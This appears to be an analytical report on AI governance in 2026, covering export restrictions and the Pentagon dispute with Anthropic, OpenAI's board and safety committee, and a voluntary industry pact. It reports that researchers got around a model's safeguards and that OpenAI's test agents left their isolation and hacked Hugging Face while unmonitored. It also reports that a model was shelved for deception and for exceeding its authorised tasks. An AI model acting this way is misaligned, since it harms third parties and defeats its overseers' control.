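A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the American centre's current role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The House science committee considered it in late June 2026. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected the money to let the centre do "a little bit better, and a little bit more". A statute would also make it harder for one official to abolish the centre, but it would protect the testing less if the administration could still choose the director and withhold the results.

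### The September 2026 voluntary pact

Reports of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems put pressure on the administration to do more. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company agreed to:

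- put "robust internal controls" in place
- work with an independent outside auditor who assesses whether the controls work
- set up a committee of its board to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors

The companies also said they would try to keep their AI tools from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported. Some companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. According to the accord, it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

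Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignores it breaks no federal law. He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort, though The Straits Times reported that he was only considering it. He also promised to name an overseer. In October he made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country's lead in the technology. Whether Clayton will check the companies' compliance is unclear.

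By 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on risks. It did not say in either announcement who would read the auditors' reports or what would happen after a bad one.

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that it was wise to rely so much on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Jia's point seems stronger as long as the companies pick their own auditors and nobody outside the companies sees the results.

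Biden also began with voluntary commitments, which seven companies made in July 2023 and eight more made that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). His order added compulsory reports weeks later. So far, the federal government has not added any compulsory requirements to the 2026 accord. The accord could become partly enforceable through California law, which would require a company to follow the accord's promises if it copied them into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53.

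### The case for presidential control

People elect a new president partly to change policy. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, so voters had fair notice. Biden had acted without a vote in Congress, and it would be odd if a policy that one president made alone could bind the next. Trump had the same right to cancel the order as Biden had to issue it, though opponents of the revocation can fairly complain that he ended the reports without a substitute.

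Presidents can also act much faster than Congress. Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Most of the tasks in Trump's June 2026 order were due within 30 or 60 days, while the FRONTIER Act, introduced that July, was still in House committees in September. This speed had drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the June order did not define the models it covered and relied on existing funds. When officials met AI companies on 4 August to discuss how the government would review models before launch, there was no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

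A single decision-maker can change course when the facts change, as Trump did in 2026. Critics see the same record as inconsistent. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that cuts to agencies, openness to outside interests and contradictory impulses about regulation had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. Companies and testers cannot tell how long the current position will last.

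Moving the testing centre closer to the White House might help it, because testers who work beside the president's advisers may have a better chance of being heard. Transformer found that the centre was only peripherally involved in the June 2026 decision to restrict two Anthropic models, even though its staff had apparently tested one of them days earlier. Proximity to power has not obviously harmed the UK institute, whose chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

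Some observers also hope the White House connection will bring the centre more funding. That would take longer than gaining influence, because Congress has to approve the money. In June, a House procedural rule stopped lawmakers from introducing amendments to authorise more than $20 million for the centre.

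## What happens when one official can block or release an AI model?

The federal testing centre can examine an AI model but cannot stop a company from releasing it. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a letter based on export law to restrict two Anthropic models that officials thought dangerous. He lifted the restriction 18 days later. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon as Secretary of War, had already penalised Anthropic in February, after it refused to drop two safety limits on military use of its models.

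### The June export restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend software against attack. Lutnick's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

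Accounts of the letter's scope differ. Anthropic described an order to suspend access by every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described a requirement that Anthropic get a licence from the department before giving foreign nationals access. The two have the same effect until the department grants a licence. Neither version covered American users, but Anthropic cut them off too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

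The letter cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export if the item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often used letters like this to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. But Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign person in the world. It also treated remote access to a model as an export, although the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that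 its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

Lutnick gave little explanation. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Reuters obtained a copy and reported that it mentioned possible misuse by military intelligence in China and Russia (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). Both accounts can be true if the letter named a danger without giving evidence for it.

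The evidence was apparently a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a follow-up test in which several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same code. If that is right, the restriction removed very little danger. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

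### How the restriction ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote in his second letter that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

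In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the restriction if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and computing power for joint research. It trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests.

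Lutnick used his letter to get promises from Anthropic about models that did not exist yet, though no federal statute requires such promises. Anthropic may keep them only as long as it expects another letter if it breaks them, and a later Secretary could let them lapse.

A government request was enough to get OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners that same month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite optimal. The request probably carried more weight while Anthropic's models were offline.

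Nobody outside the executive branch reviewed the restriction before it ended, and the president, who could have overruled Lutnick, did not. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the department's powers, but the case was still pending on 30 June. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules on court review of agencies.

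This arrangement failed the test from the first section because no other body could correct Lutnick's decisions in time. His signature alone was enough to put the models back on the market, even if they were dangerous.

The restriction worked quickly because Anthropic could switch the models off for everyone, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model's weights.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

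US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated surveillance by AI, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

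On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

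Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if there is a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage them. He must first consult officials, notify Congress, and find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power. A company can challenge the use of that power only before the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two places, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

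### Two courts and two answers

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended Trump's and Hegseth's measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the constitutional guarantee of free speech, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had broken Section 3252.

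The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that an official wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, the official warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By August, neither side disputed that the company had no access to models once the Pentagon was running them. Government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivering it. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before use, and that the government had given no evidence to explain why those tests would miss such a change. She also cited an email that the official who wrote the memo sent to Anthropic the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

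The Washington court was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude.

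The two rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand. Within days of losing in California, the Pentagon said Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the Washington ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026), but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

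| | Export restriction | Supply-chain designation |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by | Commerce Secretary | Secretary of War, alongside a public order from the president |
| Speed | Three days after the models' release | Announced three days after the ultimatum, formal a few days later |
| Stated reason | Possible misuse by foreign military intelligence | Possible sabotage, later distrust of the company |
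| Evidence made public | None by the government | Four-page memo and supporting records, through the lawsuits |
| First court ruling | None before the restriction ended | 26 March, 23 days after the formal designation |
| Outcome | Lutnick lifted it after 18 days | One court blocked part, another upheld the rest |
| Who can reverse it | The Secretary at any time | The Secretary, or a court on legal grounds |

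### The case for official discretion

An official who waits for proof that attackers have misused a model may act too late. Lutnick's letter took effect the day he sent it, whereas a public hearing could have revealed how to get around Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic had blocked the method.

The Pentagon's lawyers argued that judges are badly placed to second-guess predictions about national security and that deference on them should be "at its apex", in the words of a brief quoted by Law&Crime. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that they also said AI models are too vast and opaque for the military to inspect like hardware. That is a good reason for caution about AI in weapons, but it applies to every supplier's models, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon designated only Anthropic. The government said the difference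 was trust in the supplier. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that its lawyer Sharon Swingle told the Washington court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

Hegseth's broader complaint was that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations. The government has a strong claim to decide which lawful operations the military carries out, because voters can remove a president but not a company's directors. But a supplier that refuses certain uses blocks only its own product, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The complaint is stronger against an arrangement that the Pentagon says Anthropic's leaders described in December 2025. Under that arrangement, officers would have had to call the company for permission to make an exception, which would have involved it in military decisions as they were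 being made.

### The case against it

Critics of the June restriction objected mainly that it was arbitrary. Just Security said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models, and noted speculation that the restriction continued the Pentagon dispute. The evidence for that link is weak, since the Amazon report offers another explanation and the government also asked OpenAI to limit its release. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new frontier models. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Senate negotiators were considering such a power in September.

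The charge of retaliation is much stronger in the Pentagon case, where Lin found direct evidence in the officials' own words. Anthropic's lawyer also argued that the Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority in Washington nevertheless found that Hegseth had acted within the 2018 act and the constitution.

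A penalty like this can weaken safety limits at other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. One company's limits restrain the military only to the extent that its rivals keep similar ones, and rivals have less reason to keep them after seeing Anthropic penalised for its own. In July a defence bill in Congress included a ban on designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

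### Courts as late veto players

An official can act without a court's agreement, so a court is not quite a veto player. A court can overturn a decision afterwards, but only if somebody sues, and it judges whether the decision was lawful rather than whether it was wise.

Lin's first ruling came 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court. In that time, more than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. If Anthropic had sued on the day of Lutnick's letter and the court had moved as quickly, the ruling would have come on 29 June, one day before he lifted the restriction. The final rulings on the designation took almost six months in California and almost seven in Washington. Even a complete victory would not have restored Anthropic's Pentagon work, because Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

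Having two statutes also helped the government, because Anthropic had to defeat both designations to stop the Pentagon from excluding Claude. If the company had had an independent 50% chance in each court, its chance of winning both cases would have been 25%. Its partial victory was still valuable because Lin's ruling covered the broadest measures, including Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

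A court's effect also depends on how much it defers to officials. By Tsebelis's reasoning about absorption, judges who accept nearly any security judgement the Secretary makes change very little. But even a deferential court can make officials give their reasons. The public knows about the four-page memo and the government's later concessions because Anthropic sued, whereas Lutnick's decisions left no comparable record.

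Court review also protects companies from excessive caution more than it protects the public from a premature release. Anthropic and its customers could sue over the June letter because they lost access or business because of it. Someone who thought Lutnick had released the models too early would have struggled to bring a case, since American judges rarely review an official's decision to stop using a power.

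## Could OpenAI's board enforce a safety decision?

Outsiders can rarely go to court to stop an AI company from releasing a model, so the people best placed to stop a release usually work at the company or sit on its board. At OpenAI, a nonprofit board has had legal control of the business since the company first took on investors. In November 2023 the directors used their strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned five days later. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to put the nonprofit's safety powers in writing, and several events in 2026 tested those powers.

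### The nonprofit structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board controlled both. The directors answered to no shareholders, and the charter stated that their "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft, the largest investor, invested $13 billion over five years (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*) but had no formal role in governing the company.

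The board was therefore a single decision-maker. Its six members were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

### From dismissal to return

Much of what the public knows about the dismissal comes from testimony at the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He sent the board a 52-page memo that used screenshots and other material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On 16 November 2023, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to Field (2026),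 *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Altman and Brockman would presumably have voted against it, so any one of the four could have prevented the dismissal by refusing to sign.

The board announced its decision the next day. It said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard about it a minute before the public did. The board also removed Brockman as a director, and he quit the company.

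Resistance began inside OpenAI. At one meeting, Murati and other executives told the directors that the executive team would leave unless they explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Daily Journal reported Altman's testimony that, the morning after dismissing him, the directors asked him to come back. By Sunday, however, they were publicly standing by their decision, and that night they chose an outsider, Emmett Shear, to replace Murati.

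More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, then signed a letter threatening to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary led by Altman and Brockman. Nadella had offered to hire everyone. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, three days after the announcement of the dismissal he had helped bring about. Some investors considered suing the board, according to a Reuters story cited in the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics of the company.

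On 21 November Altman texted Microsoft's leaders about possible new directors, proposing a board of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Summers "too risky a proposition", and Altman asked whether Microsoft could accept the choice, according to GeekWire. Summers joined anyway. Lopatto (2026) reported that Microsoft put forward 14 names, and that only one of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined the board. Microsoft's opinion evidently mattered to Altman, but the company did not choose the directors. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman regained his seat in March 2024.

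### The part that safety played

A law firm reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development (Fortune, 2024). The published summary attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust but did not explain what caused that loss.

The former directors have since given their own explanations. Toner testified about a pattern of behaviour involving "honesty and candor" rather than any one act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She said she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. In a 2024 interview reported by Fortune, she said Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. McCauley testified about resistance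 to oversight and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported.

Some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety checks. Murati testified that Altman was untruthful about whether a new model needed review by an internal group that evaluates risky releases, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* listed the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal.

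Others dispute that safety was the reason the board fired Altman. Altman told the jury he doubted that a lack of candour was the full explanation. Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem and suggested there may have been "jealousies". Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related". None of this evidence is neutral, because the law firm was working for a board that wanted to move on, and Musk's lawyers called witnesses who would help his case.

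The accounts seem compatible. The directors seem to have acted because they could no longer rely on what Altman told them, including about safety. No public evidence shows that they were trying to stop a particular model. The episode therefore tested directly whether the board could remove a chief executive, but only indirectly whether it could enforce a safety decision.

### Legal power and the ability to use it

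No court overturned the dismissal. The directors were constrained less by law than by their dependence on employees who could resign and on a business partner willing to hire them. Microsoft's offer made it much easier for staff to leave. If most of them had left, the board would have had full legal control of a company with very few employees.

According to Fortune (2023), Toner argued afterwards that even the destruction of OpenAI might "align with the mission". That argument is persuasive only if the work would have stopped or moved somewhere safer, but the same researchers would probably have continued it at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the employees' letter because she expected Microsoft to care even less about AI safety. Some people who shared the board's concerns therefore had a reason to oppose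 its decision.

In practice, the staff and Microsoft were veto players without a formal vote. The board could announce a new chief executive on its own, but it needed their cooperation for the change to last.

The directors might have kept more of that cooperation if they had prepared better. Nadella said he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. Toner testified that Murati would not tell her team that her own conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Employees might have reacted differently if the board had given them a detailed explanation and Murati, whom it had just promoted, had backed it. Murati said she supported Altman's return because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart.

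Employees give up much less when a model is delayed than when their chief executive is removed. With a delay, they keep their jobs and their leader, and the product may still come out a month later. The board's failure in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that a board could not hold back a dangerous release.

### The October 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and given money to causes such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could challenge the plan because they supervise charities. Under pressure from both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general accepted the revised plan that October, subject to about 20 conditions.

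The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation. The business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. But on safety and security, the conditions require the directors to consider only the mission. The main powers come from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the company's charter.

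| Power | Who holds it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the company's directors | The Foundation's board, through its Class N shares | The board may choose to give up these shares |
| Remove the company's directors | The Foundation's board | Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months |
| Change the company's mission or sell most of its assets | The company, with the Foundation's written approval | Nine people sit on both boards |
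| Halt a model's release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI has not published the documents that define the committee's authority |

The Class N shares are separate from the Foundation's financial stake, which was 26% when the restructuring closed. The Foundation could sell that whole stake and still choose the company's directors, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Other shareholders would find it hard to remove a director the Foundation supported. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held about 27% and everyone else 47%. If each ordinary share carries one vote, reaching the two-thirds needed for removal without the Foundation would take all of Microsoft's votes and about 84% of the rest. If they succeeded, the Foundation would appoint the replacement.

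The Safety and Security Committee's power is closer to a direct veto on releases. The committee can require risk-reduction measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. A contract also gives it what the California agreement calls an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On paper, a release therefore needs the consent of both the company and the committee. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as directors.

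After the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Kolter's testimony in May 2026 partly answers this objection. He said the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a later review of OpenAI's compliance, welcomed this but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The company may have complied because it respects the committee, or because the committee has asked only for delays that were easy to accept.

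### How far the two boards overlap

The attorneys general gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who does not sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would be that director. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to align advanced AI with human interests. He also joined the safety committee. He is still an adviser at the federal testing centre, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

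The two agreements word this requirement differently. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) asked for at least two directors who are not on the company's board, which Christiano's appointment plainly satisfies. The California agreement refers to "at least one current NFP director", where NFP means the nonprofit. That could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave one of them, but OpenAI added a new person instead. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, still counted the condition as met.

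| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 8 | 7 |
| July 2026, after two appointments | 10 | 9 |
| September 2026, after Christiano's appointment | 11 | 9 |

Kolter and Christiano, the two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board, need the support of four of the nine who are to win a Foundation board vote. Those nine owe a duty to the mission when they act for the Foundation, and also to shareholders on most matters when they act for the company. Not For Private Gain counted six Foundation directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including Altman and the heads of two companies that are major OpenAI customers. The Foundation would receive extra shares if the company's share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years, which gives even Kolter and Christiano some financial reason to favour growth.

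OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The experience of 2023 partly supports this, because directors who attend the company's meetings are less likely to learn about a product from Twitter. But Kolter and Christiano can already attend those meetings as non-voting observers, so the Foundation could have more separate directors and still keep them informed. At Anthropic, a separate trust helps choose the company's directors.

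The committee can halt releases, but its authority may not be secure. It is part of the Foundation's board, most of whose members also run the company. The California agreement requires advance notice to the attorney general of any material change to the committee's authority, but not the attorney general's consent. If the committee blocked a very valuable model, the board could reconsider the committee's powers.

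### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It was the most serious of that summer's AI break-ins. Not For Private Gain assembled the timeline from the company's own reports and press coverage:

- **12 May:** agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began using an internal message board.
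- **27 June:** OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** the agents crashed an internal server, which the company patched.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the evaluations.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked it.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI's tools for monitoring the models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

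Employees made the decisions that mattered, which were about testing. The committee is best known for its power to halt releases, but these models had not been released, and that power does little to prevent harm that occurs before anyone proposes a release. The committee's authority also covers the company's safety practices in "model development", so it could probably have demanded a pause if it had known about the warning signs in June. It is not public whether anyone told the committee. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the committee has any staff of its own, and its members are part-time directors.

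Based on the available information, nobody outside OpenAI's testing operation acted in time to correct the decision to continue, so the arrangement failed the test from the first section. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. In August, it also paused some training and testing of its Astra models until it could run them under stricter security.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

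OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided against it. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

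This is the clearest public case of OpenAI giving up a planned release because of safety tests. Jain presented it as the company's own decision, and it is unclear whether the safety committee ordered it, approved it or was only informed. Either managers or the committee could have blocked the release even if the other wanted to go ahead, which is how it should work when a release needs the consent of both.

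But the decision does not show what would happen if managers and the committee disagreed. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. California had announced an investigation in early September, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The delay did limited harm to the company, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be a model that OpenAI could not fix quickly while a rival was selling something similar.

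### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

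The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. METR had co-written an independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

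An AI company has good reasons to protect sensitive information, since a leak could help attackers as well as competitors. Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing what the researchers sent to METR and what the policies allowed.

OpenAI made the decision as an employer. The committee might have been able to intervene if its authority over safety "processes and practices" covers dealings with outside evaluators, but OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words. A court could later award compensation if it found that the company had broken the law, perhaps including SB 53's whistleblower protections, but that would come too late to keep the researchers working on the models being tested that autumn.

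The dismissals may also affect the committee's other work, because part-time directors depend on employees to tell them when a test has gone badly. If the dismissals have made employees more reluctant to raise problems, the committee will have fewer chances to use its veto, regardless of why the company dismissed people.

### The attorneys general before and after harm

Delaware's Department of Justice served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2 November 2026). California has sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it misled the public about its safeguards.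 According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and gave investigators little useful information in response to subpoenas.

The state still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI itself has called the attack a potential "warning shot" about loss of control and has asked Governor Newsom for stronger rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits.

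Each attorney general could open a case and investigate without the agreement of the other or the governor, so one official's loss of interest would be less likely to end all scrutiny. But neither can impose a penalty or a court order without a judge's agreement.

The attorneys general were much closer to being veto players in 2025. OpenAI wanted to restructure without a court fight, so it gave up its original plan to keep both of them from objecting. They had this influence because OpenAI wanted to make a change and could not easily proceed without knowing whether they would object.

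Their position is weaker now, and it varies with the type of decision:

| Decision | Notice owed to the attorney general | Likely time for action |
|---|---|---|
| Change of control, change of mission or reduction of the Class N rights | 21 days | Before the change, through a court |
| Material change to the safety committee's authority | Advance notice, with no fixed period in the California agreement | Possibly before |
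| Testing or releasing a model | No specific notice | Usually after harm |

Even 21 days is short. The first ruling in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon was unusually fast and still took almost that long, and the attorney general would also need time to study the proposal before suing.

On model safety, the attorneys general mainly act after harm has occurred. The California agreement provides for quarterly meetings with senior company staff and twice-yearly meetings with members of the Foundation's board. The message board appeared in May and the attack came in July, so the whole sequence could have happened between two quarterly meetings. The committee's members have legal duties to the mission, so in principle the officials could act earlier if the committee was about to approve a dangerous model for commercial reasons, but they would have to know about it first.

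The prospect of a lawsuit may still affect decisions before they are made, and it could have made OpenAI more cautious about GPT-6.1 Astra. The agreement is fairly durable because neither side can end it without the other's written consent, but a future attorney general could choose not to enforce it.

California's attorney general is suing OpenAI under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances, and is asking for an injunction as well as penalties. If a judge ordered OpenAI to put certain safeguards in place before running similar tests, the state would have a way to prevent a dangerous experiment instead of only punishing the company afterward. The judge would decide how strict those safeguards were, and someone would still have to check that OpenAI was using them.

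## Do Anthropic's trust and other companies' safety policies bind their leaders?

Most of the nonprofit directors who supervise OpenAI also sit on the company's board. Anthropic instead lets a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose most of its directors. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the documents for that sale describe in detail how the trust works and who can overrule it.

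The trust influences who runs Anthropic, but the company's promises about dangerous models are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's leaders can rewrite that policy, and in February 2026 they changed its central promise.

### The trustees and their powers

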